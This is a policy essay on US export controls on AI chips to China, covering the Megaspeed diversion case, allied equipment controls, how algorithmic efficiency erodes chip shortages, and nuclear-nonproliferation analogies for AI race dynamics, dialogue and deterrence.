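The November rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the American government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. Three weeks after Washington tightened its controls in 2023, a newly formed Singapore company took over Megaspeed from a holding company owned by the businesswoman Alice Huang. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. The Chinese technology company Alibaba then committed to becoming its main customer, and lenders provided billions of dollars. Megaspeed spent billions on chips, which its suppliers could sell to it without a licence because it was Singaporean on paper.

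McGuire, who sets out this history, adds that Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but chips kept reaching the company through other Nvidia customers. One possible source is Aivres, a Californian affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023, but its rules did not bar sales of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the country. As with Khan's nuclear suppliers, a seller that checked only its own customer could miss where the goods were going.

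Reuters later examined 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. According to the report, carried by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), they include a $1.52 billion order by an Alibaba subsidiary for 440 Blackwell systems, as part of an agreement to supply computing power from data centres abroad. The records do not show any hardware reaching China or identify who used the computing power. Megaspeed denies breaking the law. Alibaba says it has never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions, and disputes Washington's decision on 23 November to blacklist its subsidiary along with Megaspeed.

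Chinese companies may have gained access to restricted chips in two ways, by smuggling them into China and by renting them abroad. Smuggling was illegal throughout, but renting chips in Malaysia or Thailand to a Chinese company was often legal until November 2026, even though it gave the company much of what the export ban was supposed to deny it. Better policing can reduce smuggling, but only a change in the rules could stop the renting. Some hardware also seems to reach China. In *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, Yang (2026) found procurement records for Nvidia chips from institutions that should not have been able to buy them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

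### Allies and the missing suppliers' group

Chips have no equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States has mostly written its own rules and applied them to foreign companies by claiming authority over chips made abroad with American technology. This works best against firms such as TSMC that depend on American tools and customers. It works less well for chipmaking equipment, because the most important machines are made in the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own export laws.

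The MATCH Act would pressure those governments. Its targets include ASML's immersion lithography machines, which McGuire considers the most sophisticated chipmaking tools still available to China. Allies would have 150 days to bring their controls into line. An earlier version banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators softened the ban to a requirement for American permission. A ban on new sales alone would leave China with the machines it has already bought, but those machines need maintenance. ASML expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China, so much of the financial loss from this American policy would fall on the Netherlands.

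Commercial interests also slowed the nuclear suppliers, but rival powers could agree that they did not want other countries to have the bomb. The Soviet Union therefore helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and China joined in 2004. Chip controls, by contrast, target one of the two leading AI powers, which will not help enforce them. A nuclear buyer can also qualify for many exports by accepting inspections, while a Chinese company has no comparable way to gain access to Blackwell chips. In July, Beijing denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

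The small number of suppliers partly makes up for this. Nuclear exporters had to watch thousands of firms making pumps, valves and special steel. An agreement among the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea would cover nearly all the equipment and factories used to make the most advanced chips.

### Whether the controls have slowed China

China is short of advanced chips. Huawei, its leading maker of AI chips, produces far fewer than Nvidia, and Chinese companies have paid heavily for computing power abroad. One Alibaba subsidiary paid about $4.2 billion in advance for capacity in Southeast Asia, AsiaOne reports. In November, according to Reuters, Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia-powered capacity outside China because they feared Washington would tighten its restrictions on remote access.

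The best Chinese models are only some months behind the strongest publicly released American models, though the leading American companies also have better models they have not released. Chinese companies are also learning to use domestic hardware. DeepSeek, for example, has adapted models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. It is easier to switch to new chips for answering users' questions than for training a leading model, but the switch still helps training indirectly, because each Huawei chip that serves users can free an Nvidia chip for other work.

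The controls may be working even if the gap between the best models is small, because companies also need chips to run experiments and to serve many users at once. A country could have one excellent model and still be unable to use it on the scale of its rival. Chinese chipmakers were already behind TSMC before 2022, so the chip shortage does not prove that the controls have succeeded.

To measure the effect of the controls, one would have to estimate what would have happened without them. This requires knowing how many Nvidia chips Chinese companies would have bought and how many they got anyway by smuggling or renting. McGuire considers the number diverted the most important question for the congressional hearings, and Huang did not answer it. The estimate also depends on how Huawei would have done in a market where Nvidia could sell freely. AI Frontiers points out that export controls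 encourage substitution, so some of Huawei's progress may be a result of the policy. Nobody has good figures for all of this. The controls have very probably reduced China's supply of computing power by a large amount, but their effect on what its best models can do is much less certain.

### How efficiency wears the controls down

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a country that is short of chips can reach a given capability later. Suppose the compute needed for that capability falls k-fold each year, and a country has only 1/R of what is needed today. After t years the requirement has fallen by a factor of k to the power t. The country catches up when that factor equals R, which gives

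t = ln R / ln k

With a tenfold shortage (R = 10) and k = 3, the delay is 2.1 years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. This makes k about 2.8 and the delay 2.2 years, with a range of 1.4 to 3.9. The paper's data end in 2023, and AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so k may well be higher today. At k = 10, a tenfold shortage would cause a delay of only one year.

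The formula assumes that the country's computing power stays the same. If it doubles every year while k is 3, the delay falls from 2.1 years to 1.3. The formula also assumes that the country gets efficiency gains as quickly as everyone else, which is reasonable if developers publish their methods but less so if they keep them secret. Finally, it measures the delay in reaching a fixed capability, and the leader will have advanced further by then.

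Chip controls might also slow the search for better methods, which would lower k for the restricted country. The evidence is mixed. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common Nvidia chip. No export control could realistically deny anyone so few chips. But Scher also cites findings that the gains from some of the most important innovations differ between small and large scale, and industry reports that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones. A lab with few chips may therefore have plenty of good ideas but be slow to find out which ones work.

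One also cannot safely use the formula in reverse to work out China's chip shortage from the gap between public models. If that gap were six months, the formula with k = 3 would imply only a 1.7-fold shortage. The real shortage could be much larger, because Chinese labs can learn from American research and the outputs of American models.

### Checking customers, tracking chips and protecting weights

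Regulators can ask sellers to find out who really owns a customer and who will use its chips. Such checks might have caught Megaspeed, a company with almost no money that was ordering billions of dollars' worth of hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a global register of chips and limits built into the hardware, though it acknowledges that some of these mechanisms are not ready. Location checks are simpler. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. On 30 November Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install software that can track the chips for government audits. Tracking can reveal that a chip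 has moved to China, but not that a chip in Malaysia is working for a customer in Beijing, so regulators need customer checks as well.

Weights are much harder to control because they are just a file. A thief can copy them without removing the original, and the owner may never notice. Companies can limit which employees have access and how much data can leave their servers, but these measures protect only weights that a company wants to keep secret. Many developers publish open-weight models, which anyone may download. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that very little can stop such a model from spreading once it is released, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with further training. The United States has now cancelled the Diffusion Rule, whose control on weights did not cover open models. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, an American control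 could at most protect the lead that closed American models have over them.

### Whether chips are like fissile material

Klyman and Piliero accept that AI and nuclear weapons both depend on scarce physical inputs, but they think the differences matter more. They argue that peaceful and military nuclear work separate at recognisable points, while a model that helps to design medicines may also help someone to make a nerve agent. They overstate the nuclear separation, because an enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Inspectors can at least measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, whereas no measurement of a chip or a training run shows whether the resulting model will be used for harm.

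A basic bomb will take about as much uranium in twenty years as it does today, while the compute needed for a dangerous capability keeps falling. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to stop training runs above a compute threshold, but concede that any fixed threshold would soon be out of date, so they suggest that a panel of experts revise it regularly.

AI Frontiers makes the more basic objection that an export cartel must control an input nobody else can get without it, and that AI has no such input because other countries will eventually learn to make advanced chips. They probably will, but the same was true of enrichment. According to Kemp, most states can now build a basic centrifuge without help, yet export controls still delayed some of them. A leading chip factory is far harder to build than a 1960s centrifuge, and no country has yet reproduced ASML's best machines. AI Frontiers accepts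 that controls delay other countries, so the disagreement is largely about how long the delay would last and what governments should do with the time.

Smuggled chips also become outdated within a few years, so the buyer needs more, whereas a state that smuggles in enough uranium for a bomb can keep it for decades. A leak therefore does less lasting damage to chip controls than to uranium controls, provided that suppliers close it. Stolen or published weights cannot be taken back, though a newer model may make them less important.

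AI Frontiers argues that even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's strategic position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This weakens the case for keeping AI out of a country altogether, since a slightly older model may be good enough for most military and commercial purposes. But it also means that controls can have an effect even if they don't keep AI out, because a country with fewer chips can run fewer copies of whatever model it has.

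## Reducing the reasons to race in AI

Export controls reduce a rival's supply of chips, but they don't remove anyone's reasons to hurry. Sagan's three explanations for why states build nuclear weapons (security, domestic politics and norms) help sort those reasons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the scholars who discuss the phrase "arms race" reject it for AI as a whole, because AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful where the technologies differ, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

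### Fear, interests and prestige

Officials talk openly about fear of a rival's lead. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American AI companies had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a more extreme fear, that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could speed up all military innovation and dominate its rivals. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. But leaders have an interest in citing national security, as Sagan warned about nuclear decisions, and an AI company that wants lighter regulation can also cite the Chinese threat.

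Companies also race against each other for customers, investors and staff. The nuclear models leave out this kind of race because only governments ran weapons programmes, although scientists lobbied for the bomb and firms sold parts for it. OpenAI and Anthropic would compete even if China had no AI industry, so an agreement with Beijing would not end their race. A domestic law could slow it, because a government can bind all the companies on its territory. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that rules for the most advanced AI models need to cover only the five to ten biggest companies. But a government that fears China may not want to slow its own companies down. In September 2026, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a Reuters story that ChinaTechNews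 carried as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Government departments have their own interests. Bessent had spoken publicly of differences between his department and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, but played them down after the November summit. Policies that look to Beijing like a settled American strategy may partly result from one department winning an argument with another.

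The evidence for prestige as a motive is thinner. Hatz describes a 2022 study by Joslyn Barnhart, who used the space race to show how prestige drives technological competition and suggested parallels with the United States and China. After the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit in April 1961, President Kennedy asked for a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). He may have prestige in mind, but a leader worried about security might say the same. Showing that prestige matters would require a decision that neither fear nor profit explains, which Sagan tried to find in France's nuclear programme. If prestige does matter, the lack of agreement on what would count as winning in AI is a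 problem that the space race did not have. The moon landing gave the Americans a victory that everyone recognised, and no later contest in space drew the same effort.

### Whether export controls feed the race

Critics argue that chip controls lower China's chance of success (p in the toy calculation) but raise the value it places on having its own industry (B). A ban shows Chinese companies that Washington can cut them off at any time. They then buy from Huawei even when Nvidia's chips are better, and their orders pay for Huawei to improve. American officials see the improvement and tighten the controls again.

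Supporters reply that China wanted its own chips long before October 2022. It set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014, and its *Made in China 2025* plan, published in 2015, aimed for 70 percent self-sufficiency in core components and materials. In 2017 it announced that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. These dates show that the controls didn't create the government's ambition, but they leave room for a narrower criticism. Before 2022 most Chinese technology companies wanted the best chips they could buy, which were Nvidia's, and the controls gave them a reason to want self-sufficiency too. Some of the effort before 2022 was also a response to American pressure, since Washington cut off the telecoms firm ZTE in 2018 and began restricting Huawei in 2019.

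The loosening of export controls in January 2026 partly tested whether Chinese buyers were turning to Huawei only because they had no choice. If so, they should have rushed to order the H200 once licences became possible. Bessent instead described "a paucity of orders" as China builds its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. Supporters of the controls can take this as proof that Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency whatever Washington did. Critics can answer that three years of controls had already taught Chinese buyers not to depend on an American supplier, and that loosening the controls later could not reverse this. The test is also inconclusive because the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip.

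Self-sufficiency also doesn't imply racing, since a country that makes its own chips may still test its models carefully. To show that the controls provoke racing, critics would need evidence that Chinese developers release models sooner or with less testing as a result, which is much harder to observe than orders for Huawei chips.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters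 of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

The draft seems mainly meant to protect technology that China now considers valuable, and it does not look much like retaliation. When China retaliated against American tariffs in 2025, it restricted rare earths and cut supplies to the United States and other countries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The AI draft lets foreigners keep downloading the open-weight models they already use, and it came a month before Washington's newest chip rule. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. However, a licensing system would also make it easier for China to retaliate later.

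Even if controls make China more determined, they might make the race safer by widening the American lead. Hatz summarises a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford and co-authors that combines the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with features of patent races, such as uncertainty and the advantage of being first. In the model, races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. The intuition is that a developer with a year's lead can spend six months on testing and still finish first, while a developer with a month's lead cannot. The best public American and Chinese AI models are only months apart, so this is a serious argument for controls, provided that they widen the gap and the leader uses the extra time for safety.

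Stafford and co-authors also found that investing in safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. To take an invented example, suppose a government values being first at 15 and a disaster at −100. If it deploys a system at once, the chance of disaster is 20 percent and its expected result is 15 − 20 = −5. If it tests for a year, it loses first place but cuts the risk to 4 percent, for an expected result of −4, so it waits. Now a new safety technique halves both risks. The expected result becomes 15 − 10 = 5 for deploying at once and −2 for waiting, so the government deploys. The chance of disaster has risen from 4 to 10 percent, even though the technique works as intended. Sharing safety research with a rival is therefore safer if each side also has less to gain from being first.

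### What dialogue can change

Talks can reduce mistaken fears about a rival's progress. The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 American investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving because of the news. By then the project had other purposes and a large organisation behind it. Information is more likely to slow a race if it comes early, and it can speed the race up if it shows that the rival is closer than expected.

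Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued in July that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing could reason the same way, which gives each side a motive to learn more than it reveals. Hatz describes research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that more complex safety technologies required more trust and technical cooperation, because sharing them could expose sensitive information. It would probably be easier for governments to exchange a list of dangerous AI capabilities to test for than the details of how a model's safeguards work.

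The US and Chinese governments agreed in May 2026 to start talks on AI safety. They held a first discussion in September, as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz notes that the announcement did not make clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither country promised to slow its AI development or limit what its companies build. In October, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed what the next round should settle: a shared definition of major risk, deadlines for reporting incidents, and consequences for a side that fails to report.

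That round was due in November, though Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave no exact date. On 10 November Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November, the day the new American chip rule took effect. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). On 24 November an opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced that the round had taken place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December,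 at the G20 summit in Miami.

An incident channel is worth having even if the race continues, because it could stop an accident from becoming a crisis. But it does little to reduce the motives for racing. The promise to keep a human in command of weapons also does little, since a country can honor it and still hurry to build the best model.

### Sharing the benefits

Some researchers propose offering other countries a share of AI's benefits if they accept limits, much as the NPT offers civilian nuclear technology. One such proposal, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), is named after the Atoms for Peace programme. Hatz sets out the three commitments that participating states would make: to regulate the most advanced AI at home, to share its benefits widely, and to jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs, mainly chips, to states that stay outside.

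Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement works out a similar bargain in more detail:

1. Each government makes its companies give notice before very large training runs, protect their model weights, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. A company that refuses cannot assemble large numbers of advanced chips.
2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, promotes research and access to AI and checks whether national rules meet common safeguards.
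3. Only states that comply with the agency's safeguards may import the most advanced chips.
4. The participants make the import rule enforceable, first by giving each chip an identity number in a registry, then by following its chain of ownership with random audits, and later by building security features into the chips themselves.

Unlike the current American rules, the agreement would let a Chinese company qualify for the best chips by accepting inspections. Belfield thinks the supply chain makes this practical. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He concedes that the case would be much weaker if algorithms became far more efficient or developers could spread training over many small sites. The first step has also lost political support since Belfield wrote in September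 2024. In January 2025, Trump revoked the executive order behind the American reporting rules that Belfield wanted to build on.

The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed that an international body control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were in place. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Hatz also discusses Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who add excessive secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics to the reasons the plan failed. China could raise the same objection to the Secure Chips Agreement as the Soviet Union did to the Baruch Plan, since the United States and its allies would control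 the chips and have the most influence over the safeguards. To have a chance of Chinese agreement, it would have to limit the leading American companies from the start, and nothing in current American policy suggests such limits are likely.

Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed because the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading further. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. Rivals of equal strength may find it easier to reach an agreement, but until they do, their race is at its most dangerous, according to Stafford and co-authors. Widening the American lead might therefore make the next few years safer but delay a treaty.

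Sharing can also spread the capability it is meant to contain. Civilian nuclear help had this effect in Fuhrmann's data, though Miller showed it could also give suppliers leverage. For AI, the balance between spread and leverage depends on what the supplier shares. A supplier can cut off a customer who uses a model over the internet. Chips in a foreign data centre are harder to get back, and the Megaspeed affair suggests that someone other than the buyer can easily end up using them. The supplier cannot take back model weights once they are published.

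The United States now promotes AI exports for commercial and strategic reasons. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support the export of complete packages of chips, models and applications, partly so that other countries would not come to depend on Chinese technology. This resembles the benefit-sharing that "Chips for Peace" proposes, but it lacks the accompanying promise to regulate advanced AI at home. Buyers become dependent on American suppliers, which gives Washington leverage, but they also gain data centres and trained engineers that they would keep if relations broke down. Fuhrmann's results suggest that buyers with dangerous neighbours need the closest scrutiny, because they have the strongest reasons to turn civilian capacity to military use.

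The exports may also make China feel more threatened. In November, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (Zeng, 2026) reported that China's foreign ministry was asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Its spokesperson answered that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles. Critics of the NPT have long made the same complaint about its club of privileged states.

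### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats terrorists and great powers differently, and Hendrycks and colleagues want nonproliferation aimed at terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would protect their model weights from theft, and models would have safeguards against misuse. The United States and China could both want this, as the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the NPT. But open-weight models bypass many of these measures, and China's draft controls would not affect models already published.

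Between great powers, the strategy relies on deterrence. If one state seems about to gain decisive superiority through AI, its rivals have reason to stop it, because it might lose control of its system or use it against them. They could use cyberattacks to spoil a training run or, in the extreme, strike data centres. If every government expects this response, none has much to gain from racing ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside the centres.

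In the p × B rule, the threat of sabotage lowers p and raises C. It might also lower B, because a government that knows its rival cannot win outright has less to fear from coming second.

The main objection is that nobody can easily tell when to act. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack, which is hard to miss. Here a government would have to strike before any attack had happened, based on intelligence about how capable a rival's software would become. If it struck too early, it could start a war between nuclear powers over an ordinary commercial model, and if it waited for proof, it might be too late. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems", which have no clean technical solution. Another worry is that sabotage may delay a programme while strengthening the motive behind it, as Iran's reaction to the attacks on its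 nuclear sites suggests.

### Whether being first matters

All these proposals assume that the first country to build a much better AI would gain a great deal. Ding disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that, over decades, a technology with uses across the whole economy brings power mainly to the country that adopts it most widely, and much less to the country that invents it or dominates the newest industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine tools and mass-production methods through many industries and trained many ordinary engineers to use them. Japan overtook American firms in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but its economy never overtook that of the United States, where computers spread more widely.

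If Ding is right, both governments overestimate B. A lead of a few months in the best model would matter little compared with the skills of millions of workers and the willingness of hospitals, factories and offices to change how they work. A government could then let its companies spend longer on testing without giving up much national power, although an individual company might still lose its customers.

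Ding's theory also implies that export controls would achieve little by keeping China's best model six months behind, but could slow the spread of AI through its economy by causing a lasting shortage of chips. The controls would then mostly harm ordinary civilian use, which would make them harder to present as a narrow security measure and give China more reason to replace American suppliers.

Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that superintelligence is unlike machine tools. The technologies Ding studied did not improve themselves, whereas AI already does part of the research for the next generation, so a small lead could grow quickly. A military breakthrough might also matter long before the rest of the economy had adapted. So far, the best public Chinese models have stayed within months of the American ones even as AI has taken on more of the research, which suggests that leads do not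 yet grow very fast. But this comparison leaves out the stronger models that American companies have not released, which a government that fears a runaway lead will worry about most.
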